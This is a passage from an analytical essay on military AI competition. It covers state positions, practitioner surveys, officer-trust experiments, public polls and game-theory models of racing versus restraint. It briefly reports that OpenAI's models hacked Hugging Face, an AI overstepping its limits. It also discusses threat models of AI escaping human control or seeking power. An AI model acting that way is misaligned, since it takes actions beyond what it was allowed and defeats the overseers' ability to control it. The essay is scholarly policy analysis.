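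South Korea also has a dangerous neighbour, but its emphasis is different. It describes how AI could improve surveillance, help armies to spare civilians and detect violations of arms control agreements. It has a pilot project that uses AI to make a peacekeeping camp in South Sudan safer. It acknowledges automation bias, unintended escalation and other dangers, but warns that "overly risk-centric or restrictive governance discourses may stifle innovation". It considers legally binding rules premature. South Korea never mentions North Korea in its statement, so linking its enthusiasm to its neighbour is only a reasonable guess.

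Britain comes closest to stating the full trade-off. It warns that a "rush to adopt AI capabilities" for strategic advantage could lead countries to use AI in legally, ethically or technically unacceptable ways. It expects AI to shorten decision times dramatically and make an enemy's intentions harder to read. But it argues that global stability "requires the ambitious, but responsible development of military AI", and wants to reduce the risks of AI's "use, misuse or disuse".

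By including the word "disuse", Britain treats going without AI as a danger, alongside the dangers of having it. Unlike Hegseth, it does not say which is worse. In November 2024 the British defence ministry also gave its staff instructions on how to put its ethical principles for AI into practice, though this does not show how strictly they follow them.

The European Union writes that "the very advantages of speed and scale" also create the challenges, because faster operations leave less time for human judgement and more room for misunderstanding. This complicates any attempt to weigh gains against threats. A military can remove some dangers without giving up anything it wants, for instance by correcting an old target database, but if it slows its software down so that people can think, it gives up part of the reason for buying it.

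### Why governments differ

A nearby threat seems to make a government more willing to build military AI, but it does not determine what the government says about the dangers or limits. Ukraine and South Korea both have hostile neighbours, yet one stresses the risks and the other the benefits. Pakistan, which has fought several wars with India, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. It may expect to lose a long competition with India, whose economy is much larger, in which case a ban would protect it. Pakistan also wants fair access to peaceful uses of AI, so it does not oppose the technology itself.

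Alliances give states reasons both to adopt military AI and to worry about it. Britain and South Korea have to fight alongside American forces, so they have a reason to keep up with American technology even without pressure from an enemy. An ally can also get AI from the United States without building all of it, which makes adoption cheaper but leaves the ally dependent on a supplier. Some governments told the United Nations that they worry about "excessive reliance on external providers". A state in that position could fear both falling behind its rival and losing access to its ally's technology.

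Industrial capacity affects how much a state stands to gain. China can draw on the world's largest makers of cheap drones, so a war fought with masses of small drones looks like an opportunity. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all have advanced military AI to protect from new rules. In the talks on autonomous weapons, all four insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of what the talks cover, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They pointed out that the word is in the talks' mandate. Most other states wanted to drop it, which would allow the talks to cover more kinds of weapon.

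Serbia, which has no comparable industry, asks for mandatory legal and ethical frameworks. A country that can't build the most advanced systems has little to lose from such rules, and other countries' weapons could harm it. Peru wants strict human control over the use of force, but it also asks for "equitable access to knowledge and technological capabilities". Some states that favour limits therefore also want a share of the gains, and their support for limits might weaken if the technology became cheaper.

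## What officers, officials and the public say when asked

Nearly all the American national security practitioners in a 2026 survey expected AI to help their country's military. Many also thought the risk of AI causing a catastrophe was higher than society should tolerate. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, put more than 70 questions to 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of them work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Almost half of that group had worked at the Pentagon, and the sample included retired generals and former under secretaries.

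When practitioners were asked where AI offers the military most, 73 per cent chose cyber defence and 61 per cent chose intelligence analysis. Only 2 per cent saw no significant opportunity. When they were asked to rank their concerns about bringing AI into the military, nobody put "no concerns" in their top three, and 62 per cent included the danger that AI will speed up operations beyond what commanders can control. These practitioners therefore expect gains and know of threats, which is consistent with steps one and two of the argument.

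It is hard to tell whether respondents think military AI's benefits outweigh its risks, because the survey asked them to compare the two directly only for nuclear command and control. Forty-two people answered that question, mostly specialists in defence or weapons of mass destruction. Half thought the risks were greater, 21 per cent were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. People are likely to be more cautious about nuclear weapons than about anything else, so these answers are weak evidence of how they would rate software for logistics or drones.

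### Risk above the acceptable level

The survey also asked respondents to estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and to give the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains a country gets from leading in AI. Of those who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit.

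Only 56 people did so, so the 61 per cent is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole sample. About 25 of them, or 45 per cent of the 56, clearly thought the risk too high, because they chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. The other nine chose the same range for both, and some may have thought the risk acceptable, since someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and the limit at 4 per cent could give the same answer to both questions. Even in a random sample of 56 people, the 61 and 45 per cent figures would each have a margin of error of about 13 points.

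The comparison also doesn't show that these people want the United States to slow down. The first question covers catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, and 72 per cent of practitioners ranked hostile uses of AI, such as biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to the country. An official might put the total risk at 6 per cent and accept 3 per cent for the sake of American leadership. If 5 of those 6 percentage points would remain after the United States dropped out of the competition, the official could support staying in without contradicting either answer.

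The survey is better evidence that many insiders take the dangers seriously. Their median estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Most can't have thought this would mean mass death, because only 26 per cent put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 10 per cent or more. IST stopped collecting answers six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so that incident can't have raised the estimates.

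### Who paid and who answered

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, supported the survey as IST's partner. It also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and nothing suggests that they altered any answers. A sponsor's interests are more likely to affect which questions a survey asks. This survey asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for AI leadership, but the published results include no question about how much risk of losing a war they would accept to improve safety.

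Recruitment probably had a larger effect. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. About a third of those invited finished it. Of these, 85 per cent already worked on the risks or opportunities of AI, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of officers who rarely think about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. Such people could be unusually worried about AI or unusually keen on it, but the keen ones may have been less willing to spend up to 50 minutes on questions about catastrophe.

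### Speed, safety and red lines

These practitioners were almost evenly divided on whether to put speed or safety first. Thirty-eight per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed, a gap between the last two of about three people. Strong support was more common for safety (12 per cent) than for speed (2 per cent).

In written comments, many respondents complained that the government is too slow. About a quarter of the comments on what holds back military AI blamed outdated purchasing, and one person wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others complained that the government has no independent means of testing the AI it buys. Faster purchasing and better testing are compatible, but a department that speeds up purchasing before it can test will field more systems that nobody outside the vendor has checked.

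Practitioners agreed much more about nuclear weapons. Ninety-six per cent said that only humans should decide to use them, and 89 per cent said that AI should not control nuclear command systems on its own. Support was lower for limits on things militaries already do or may soon want to do. Seventy per cent would forbid AI to start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states, but only 56 per cent would forbid it to use lethal force without human authorisation. The fewest, 52 per cent, would forbid mass surveillance by AI. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which were the least popular red lines that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report. Some respondents may have left out a red line because they found it too vague or too hard to enforce, rather than because they opposed it.

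Most practitioners (61 per cent) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 per cent were opposed. Yet they rated international coordination the least effective of the survey's listed ways to reduce catastrophic risk. They seem to think agreements are worth seeking even though they may not work well. This is reasonable if trying has few drawbacks, but it gives a government little reason to postpone its own weapons while it negotiates.

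### What makes officers trust AI

Opinion surveys like IST's show what people say about AI in general. Lushenko, of the US Army War College, used an experiment to find out what makes officers trust a particular system. In October 2023 nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals, each read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes how the scenarios randomly combined nine features:

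- whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- how far it acted on its own
- how many civilians died
- how many friendly soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. Because the combinations of features were random, differences in the ratings show how much each feature mattered. Civilian deaths mattered most, and the highest toll lowered trust by about 1.2 points compared with the lowest. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by about 0.4 points. Full autonomy lowered it by about 0.4 points compared with a system partly under human control. International regulation raised it by about the same amount compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost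 as much. Officers also trusted AI somewhat more for collecting intelligence than for strikes.

Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their average trust rating was around 3.6, closer to mild trust. Even fully autonomous systems averaged about 3.4. Trust fell just below the neutral point, to 2.9, in scenarios with the highest civilian toll. These officers seem willing to work with AI under conditions close to what the laws of war already require of any weapon.

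The experiment has limits besides its small, unrepresentative sample. The 2026 article presents it as evidence about strategic decisions, like the ones leaders make in a crisis. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) had presented the same experiment as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield. The earlier description fits better, because the officers read about strikes, communications and casualties and were not asked to advise a president.

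Whether the other country adopting the technology was a rival or a friend made no significant difference to officers' trust. The experiment could not really test the fear of falling behind, however. Every scenario included another adopter, such as China, Russia, France or Saudi Arabia, so officers never considered a case in which only the United States had the technology. Lushenko also defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably do what people expect of it. An American officer who learns that China has bought a similar system has no reason to think the American one works, but might have a strong reason to want it.

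Officers might therefore support AI they don't trust. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that this had to be balanced against AI's large part in the future. A single comment can't show how common this attitude is, and the experiment measured only trust.

Many civilians also use AI without trusting it much. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51 per cent of Americans said they had used AI to research a topic, but only 21 per cent thought they could trust its information most of the time. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults, found that use had risen over the past year while trust stayed low. Officers have even less freedom than civilians to avoid a tool, because superiors can order them to use it.

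Younger people entering the military may be less cautious about AI. In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Their attitude could last as they are promoted, or they could become more careful after seeing equipment fail. Training may also help, since cadets in the West Point experiment resisted wrong advice from AI better than the public did.

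### The public and other countries' weapons

Gallup tested the effect of a rival more directly in 2025. It asked Americans whether their country should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent against. When Gallup asked them to suppose other countries had developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against.

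This is some of the clearest evidence that the two claims in step two describe different people. About 39 per cent of Americans would build the weapons without being told that anyone else had them. Another 14 per cent or so would build them only if others had them, and 32 per cent would refuse even then. The 14 per cent figure is probably too low as an estimate of how many people a rival influences, because the first question mentioned conflicts with other countries and some of the 39 per cent may already have had China in mind. In the same poll, 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would attack the United States with AI within twenty years.

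The second question described the United States as already behind, whereas the Pentagon assumed in its January 2026 memo that the country was ahead. People who would support building a weapon to catch up might not support building one to extend a lead. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American competitiveness in technology, so here too the sponsor had a reason to be more interested in one question than another.

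People can want their country to match others without wanting it to be less careful. Gallup also found that majorities favour government regulation of AI, independent testing by experts and cooperation with other countries. Those questions were about AI in general, but the answers suggest that a government that skimps on testing because of a rival, as step four describes, would be going further than most of its public has asked.

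Americans are less keen on AI that chooses targets. Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March 2026, about three weeks into the air campaign against Iran. Respondents opposed the military's use of AI to select targets by 51 per cent to 36. Those born between 1997 and 2008 opposed it by 69 to 24, while the oldest group, born before 1946, supported it by 47 to 32. The young cadets in Lushenko's study trusted AI more than their elders did, but people who choose military training are unlikely to be typical of their generation.

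Two months earlier, Ipsos had asked Americans and people in eight other countries a similar question for Jungherr and colleagues. On average, respondents in every country considered it more appropriate than not for AI to identify potential targets for air strikes. The wording may explain the difference from the Quinnipiac result, because someone still has to choose from a list of potential targets. The Minab school strike and the news from Iran could also have changed some minds between January and March.

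The nine-country survey asked about six uses. A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain.

### Why people who see more risk are more supportive

The nine-country survey found a weak link between seeing risk in AI and supporting its military use. Belief in AI's benefits predicted public support much better. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, compared with 0.45 for each point of perceived benefit and 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force.

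Jungherr and colleagues offer two main explanations for the link with risk, but their data can't distinguish between them. One is the security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous, and expect other countries to use it anyway, conclude that their own country needs it too. The other is that people who know more about AI, or think it more important, see both its dangers and its uses, so a high risk score from them may simply reflect a belief that AI is powerful.

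Other results from the survey count against the security dilemma as the main explanation. If support came from fear of a lawless world, people with little faith in international rules should be the most supportive, but the reverse was true. Trust or distrust of China made no clear difference to support in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan. People who distrusted Russia were more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but this effect was about half the size of the one for risk.

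The questions about risk also had little to do with war. They covered unemployment, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. Expecting AI to destroy jobs is no obvious reason to want it in drones.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about. Their ratings of AI's risks, its benefits, faith in international rules and support for military AI would then rise together, as the four did in this survey. Researchers could test this by reversing the wording of some statements. Gallup's result is better evidence for the fear of falling behind because its pollsters varied whether other countries had the weapons.

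### What individuals judge and what institutions do

In their foreword to the IST survey, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the "gap between judgment and action" underlies all the other findings. They think the experts are largely right, but that the experts' institutions have not acted on that judgment. The January memo seems to support them, because it treated delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, while only 29 per cent of the practitioners leaned towards speed.

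The gap is narrower on particular questions. The practitioners want humans to decide on any use of nuclear weapons, as official American policy does. They are close to evenly split over a ban on lethal autonomy, which the Pentagon has not adopted. Like Hegseth, they complain that purchasing is slow. The clearest disagreement is over testing. About three-quarters of them rated it as effective against catastrophic risk, while the memo listed it among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

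Some of the remaining difference may be due to who answered the survey, which included both current and former officials. Former officials can name an acceptable level of risk without having to cancel anything that exceeds it, while serving officials have to consider what a rival will do in the meantime. Gallup's poll shows how much thinking about a rival can change people's answers, even when they have no responsibility for the result.

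Officials also face different penalties for different mistakes. One practitioner wrote that in the military "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure". Such an institution is cautious mainly about projects that visibly fail. An officer who delays a useful system for six months of extra tests will have to explain the delay, but nobody will see the accident the tests prevented.

A military can therefore act as though AI's gains exceed its threats even when many of its members have doubts. Lushenko points out that senior officers may have to adopt AI if their leaders order it, though they keep some influence over how they develop it and train people to use it. Convincing more senior officers that AI is dangerous might lead to better training and more careful use, but would not by itself change the order.

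## Why a state may race even when it fears the technology

Step three of the argument is that rivals each do best to speed up if they think military AI's gains, or the danger of falling behind, outweigh its threats. A simple game shows when this is true, and that a state can have good reason to race even if it expects the technology to do more harm than good.

### A game of racing and restraint

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or restrain without knowing the other's choice. If only one races, it gets ahead and gains G = 4, while the other falls behind and loses L = 7. If both race, neither gets ahead, so neither gains G or loses L. L is larger than G because a state usually has more to lose from defeat than to gain from a lead.

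Every state that races also raises the risk of accidents, such as an attack that nobody ordered, and an accident can hurt either side. Let r be the expected harm to each state from the risk that one racing state adds. Each state's expected harm is then r if one state races and 2r if both do. The figures are illustrative, and the type of game depends only on how r compares with G and L.

If r = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

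| r = 2 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −9, 2 |
| A races | 2, −9 | −4, −4 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −4 by racing and −9 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get −4 each, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a Dutch minister has used the term for military AI.

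Now suppose that accidents are more costly, with r = 5.

| r = 5 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −12, −1 |
| A races | −1, −12 | −10, −10 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains (0 instead of −1), but still does better by racing if B races (−10 instead of −12). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to restrain, and racing if it does not. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither state can do better by changing its choice alone.

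| r = 8 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −15, −4 |
| A races | −4, −15 | −16, −16 |

At r = 8, A does better by restraining even if B races, because its own accidents would cost it more than falling behind.

If its rival shows restraint, a state gets G − r from racing and 0 from restraint, so racing is better if r is less than G. If its rival races, the state gets −2r from racing and −L − r from restraint, so racing is better if r is less than L. With G = 4 and L = 7, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is below 4 and an assurance game when r is between 4 and 7. When r is above 7, both states show restraint.

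Each state gets −2r if both race and 0 if both hold back, so mutual racing leaves both worse off in all three cases. At r = 5, the accident harm from one state's racing is greater than the most that state could win, but it will still race if it expects its rival to. Racing therefore doesn't show that a state thinks the gains exceed the threats.

It doesn't show the opposite either. The game leaves out gains that don't depend on a rival, such as cheaper logistics. If AI also gave every racing state a benefit of 5, both would still race at r = 2, but each would end up with a net gain of 1. An outside observer would see the same race with or without that benefit.

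### How much distrust it takes

In the assurance game, a state has to guess what its rival will do. At r = 5, racing leaves it 1 worse off if the rival restrains and 2 better off if the rival races, so it should race if it thinks the chance of the rival racing is more than one in three. This threshold is (r − G) ÷ (L − G), which rises to two in three at r = 6. A state that fears accidents more must therefore think its rival more likely to race before racing becomes its better choice.

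A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game require different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state will race even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival is holding back is enough to persuade a state to do the same. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, points out that the familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view of the race to build AI far more capable than people, calling it a "trust dilemma".

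The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a closely related model of two countries, such as the United States and China, racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace people in most economic and military work. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less effort on reducing risk. If either accelerates, both suffer the same fixed loss.

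Suppose getting AGI first is worth 100 and getting it second is worth 40, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. The expected gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 18 and in an assurance game if it is above 18.

In this model, a country should never hold back while its rival accelerates, however great the harm. Both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one of them accelerates, so the second adds nothing to it by joining. In the worked game, a country should hold back once r exceeds L, even if its rival races, because a second racer causes additional accidents. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such added harm would change their results. The worked game seems closer to ordinary military AI, since two armies with unreliable software will probably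 have more accidents than one.

Real states also choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues let their countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so that accelerating alone is worth a net 8 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it yields at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone would before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to yield at least 8 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is more likely to arrive soon. Competition over drones and targeting software has no such end point, so rivals can more easily keep each other in check by threatening to retaliate next year.

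Repetition does not always help, though. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. In a single round both choose sabotage, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Root finds that repeated rounds, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries. Adding these dangers has much the same effect as raising r in the worked game.

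### Racing to the Precipice

So far r has been fixed, but a state that has decided to race can still choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI, but they meant it to cover other technology races in which coming first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

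A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity: at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity has much the same role here as L in the worked game. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

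In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n). More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. Safety rises with µ, because cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning less when capability matters more.

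When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins. It takes just enough risk that the runner-up has no reason to compete, so its safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent.

The table gives the chance of a disaster for µ = 1.5, calculated from their formulas. At that value, the strongest possible team starts 1.5 points ahead of the weakest, and a team gains 1 point by dropping every precaution.

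| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues expected enmity and extra teams to increase the danger, but were surprised that information did too. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

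The result about information complicates arms control, which usually relies on openness. In an assurance game, states need to see that their rival is holding back. But an inspection that shows this might also reveal how close the rival is to catching up, and in this model that knowledge reduces safety. Ideally, inspectors would report on a rival's precautions without revealing its progress, but it is hard to see how they could do that reliably.

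The model supports step four of the argument better than step three. Its teams can't decide to stay out of the race, so it explains why racers cut safety but not why they race. In the model, one team also wins everything, and only the winner can cause a disaster. That might describe a race to build a uniquely powerful AI, but it doesn't fit two armies that each field thousands of drones well.

### Whether states know the risk

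In all these models, every player has the same estimate of the danger. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws partly on interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom claimed they could predict AI's effects with confidence. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

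Uncertainty about r need not change a state's choice, because a state that thinks r is equally likely to be 2 or 8 can act as if it were 5. Disagreement between states matters more, because one optimistic state is enough to make both race. Suppose A thinks r is 2 and B thinks it is 5. A will race whatever B does. B would have held back if A had, but it can see that A is going to race, so it races too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone.

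Safety research could also help start a race. Suppose two states are restraining at r = 5, and engineers then find a way to cut the accident cost to 3. The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get −6 instead of 0. If they had already been racing, the same discovery would have improved their payoff from −10 to −6. Both states would end up better off than under restraint only if the improvement were larger or there were benefits that don't depend on a rival.

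### Whether a state is a single player

The worked game treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears all of its costs. In practice, companies, armed services and politicians with different interests all influence the decision. If a company bears only a tenth of the accident cost, its share at r = 5 is 0.5. With the same G and L, the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma while its country was in an assurance game, so it would lobby for racing even when the country could safely hold back.

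The *Triple Risk* paper attributes much of the lobbying on the AI race to the technology industry, and compares it with past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. Its evidence also suggests that the American government is not a single player determined to win. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions, which a government simply trying to beat China would have little reason to do.

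Domestic disagreement can also favour restraint, if a legislature or court blocks a programme that the defence ministry wants. Either way, it makes a state's choices harder for a rival to predict, which matters most in an assurance game.

### Whether a rival can see restraint

A state can't reward restraint or punish cheating if it can't tell which has happened. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often work identically. To check compliance, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies should instead agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such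 as distinct hardware.

If this is right, many assurance games will end in a race. At r = 5, two states could both be restraining in good faith, with neither wanting a lead, and still start to race if each put the chance that the other was cheating at 40 per cent.

Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that a quicker and more open race could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. They are worried about different dangers, and knowing a rival's progress exactly could make war by mistake less likely but, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, make an accident more likely.

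### Whether a lead lasts

G and L both depend on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can catch up within months, as the evidence on distillation and leaderboards suggests, racing benefits a state less than it appears to.

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, builds on this point to argue more broadly against racing in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri criticises what the paper calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that any extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any safety gained through oversight. This belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow development considerably, and getting ahead adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks in exchange for temporary benefits.

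The evidence is weakest on how much safety rules slow developers down. Abiri points out that Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. American drug regulators cut their median review from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after reforms. These cases show that better regulation can be faster, but not that it is as fast as having no regulation. A ten-month review would also be too slow for the Pentagon, which wants new models within 30 days of their release.

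Abiri argues that China is no "wild west", noting that the company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. The example fairly rebuts the idea that China has no rules, but it also suggests that rules can cause a serious delay when leads are only months long.

Abiri's argument about short leads is stronger. Suppose that leads in the worked game are so brief that G falls from 4 to 1, while L stays at 7. At r = 2 the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, because no state would race against a rival that was holding back. The states could still race out of fear, and a little fear would be enough, because a state would race if it put the chance of its rival racing above one in six. If L also fell below 2, they would have no reason to race. But L is less likely to fall that far, because a war could still break out before the laggard catches up.

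Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year's lead brought decisive benefits. Some supporters of racing believe it would. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. On this view, past leads eroded because people were doing the research, and that will change once AI does most of it. Abiri's figures come from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't show what will happen then.

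### What superintelligence would do to the game

Aschenbrenner's claim is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power. Supporters of this doctrine expect the first country to automate AI research to keep extending its lead. That country would then use its AI to invent and mass-produce new weapons, until it could disable any rival's defences with little loss to itself. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stop anyone else from ever catching up.

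A leader who believes this will put G and L much higher. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters agree that AI will progress very quickly but think people will lose control of it, so they would put r very high. Supporters of a "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country total military dominance, so they would keep G and L within familiar limits.

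A state that holds both of the first two beliefs can still end up racing. Multiplying every figure in the r = 2 game by ten gives G = 40, L = 70 and r = 20. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but each state now loses 40 instead of 4 when both race.

Whether leaders race depends largely on how bad they think it would be to live under a rival's dominance. Suppose they value their country's free survival at 100, and each racing state adds a 30 per cent chance of human extinction, so that r is about 30. If they see domination by the rival as no better than extinction, L is 100 and they will race once they expect the rival to. If they see it as a loss of only 20, and a lead is worth less than 30 to them, they should hold back whether or not the rival races. The *Triple Risk* paper compares the first view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

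James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a decisive advantage is possible. He argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. Pruet and colleagues list decisive advantage among the open questions, and imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold, which might make missile submarines much easier to find. Fearon's objection seems strong for the near future, when a surprise attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time. But stability depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller adds in the same collection. A leader who wrongly thinks that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage will estimate L to be just as high as one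 who is right.

### Three dangers of a race to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make racing to superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring decisive power, rivals have strong reason to stop the leader by force, and an AI that powerful could also escape its builders' control.

The *Triple Risk* paper, from October 2026, expands this into three dangers for the United States. The country could be overtaken and lose the race, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI.

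The worked game assumes that two racers stay level, so it leaves out the danger of being overtaken. If one racer must win and each has an even chance, racing against a racing rival is worth (4 − 7) ÷ 2 − 2r, or −1.5 − 2r. Because L is larger than G, the average payoff is negative even without accidents. The value of r above which a state should restrain itself against a racing rival falls from 7 to 5.5. States therefore have somewhat less reason to join a race with a single winner than one that ends in a draw, provided that each believes its chance of winning is no better than even.

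War could come from leaders handing decisions to machines, or from one side's fear that the balance of power is about to shift against it permanently. The paper is fairly cautious about this risk, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so not fight over it, and because attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extraordinarily risky. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting.

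Loss of control has no real precedent in earlier arms races. A race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043.

Only some of these dangers give both countries a reason to cooperate. War and loss of control would hurt both, which makes them a much better basis for an agreement than the danger of being overtaken. Being overtaken hurts one country and benefits the other, so that danger will deter only a country that expects to lose.

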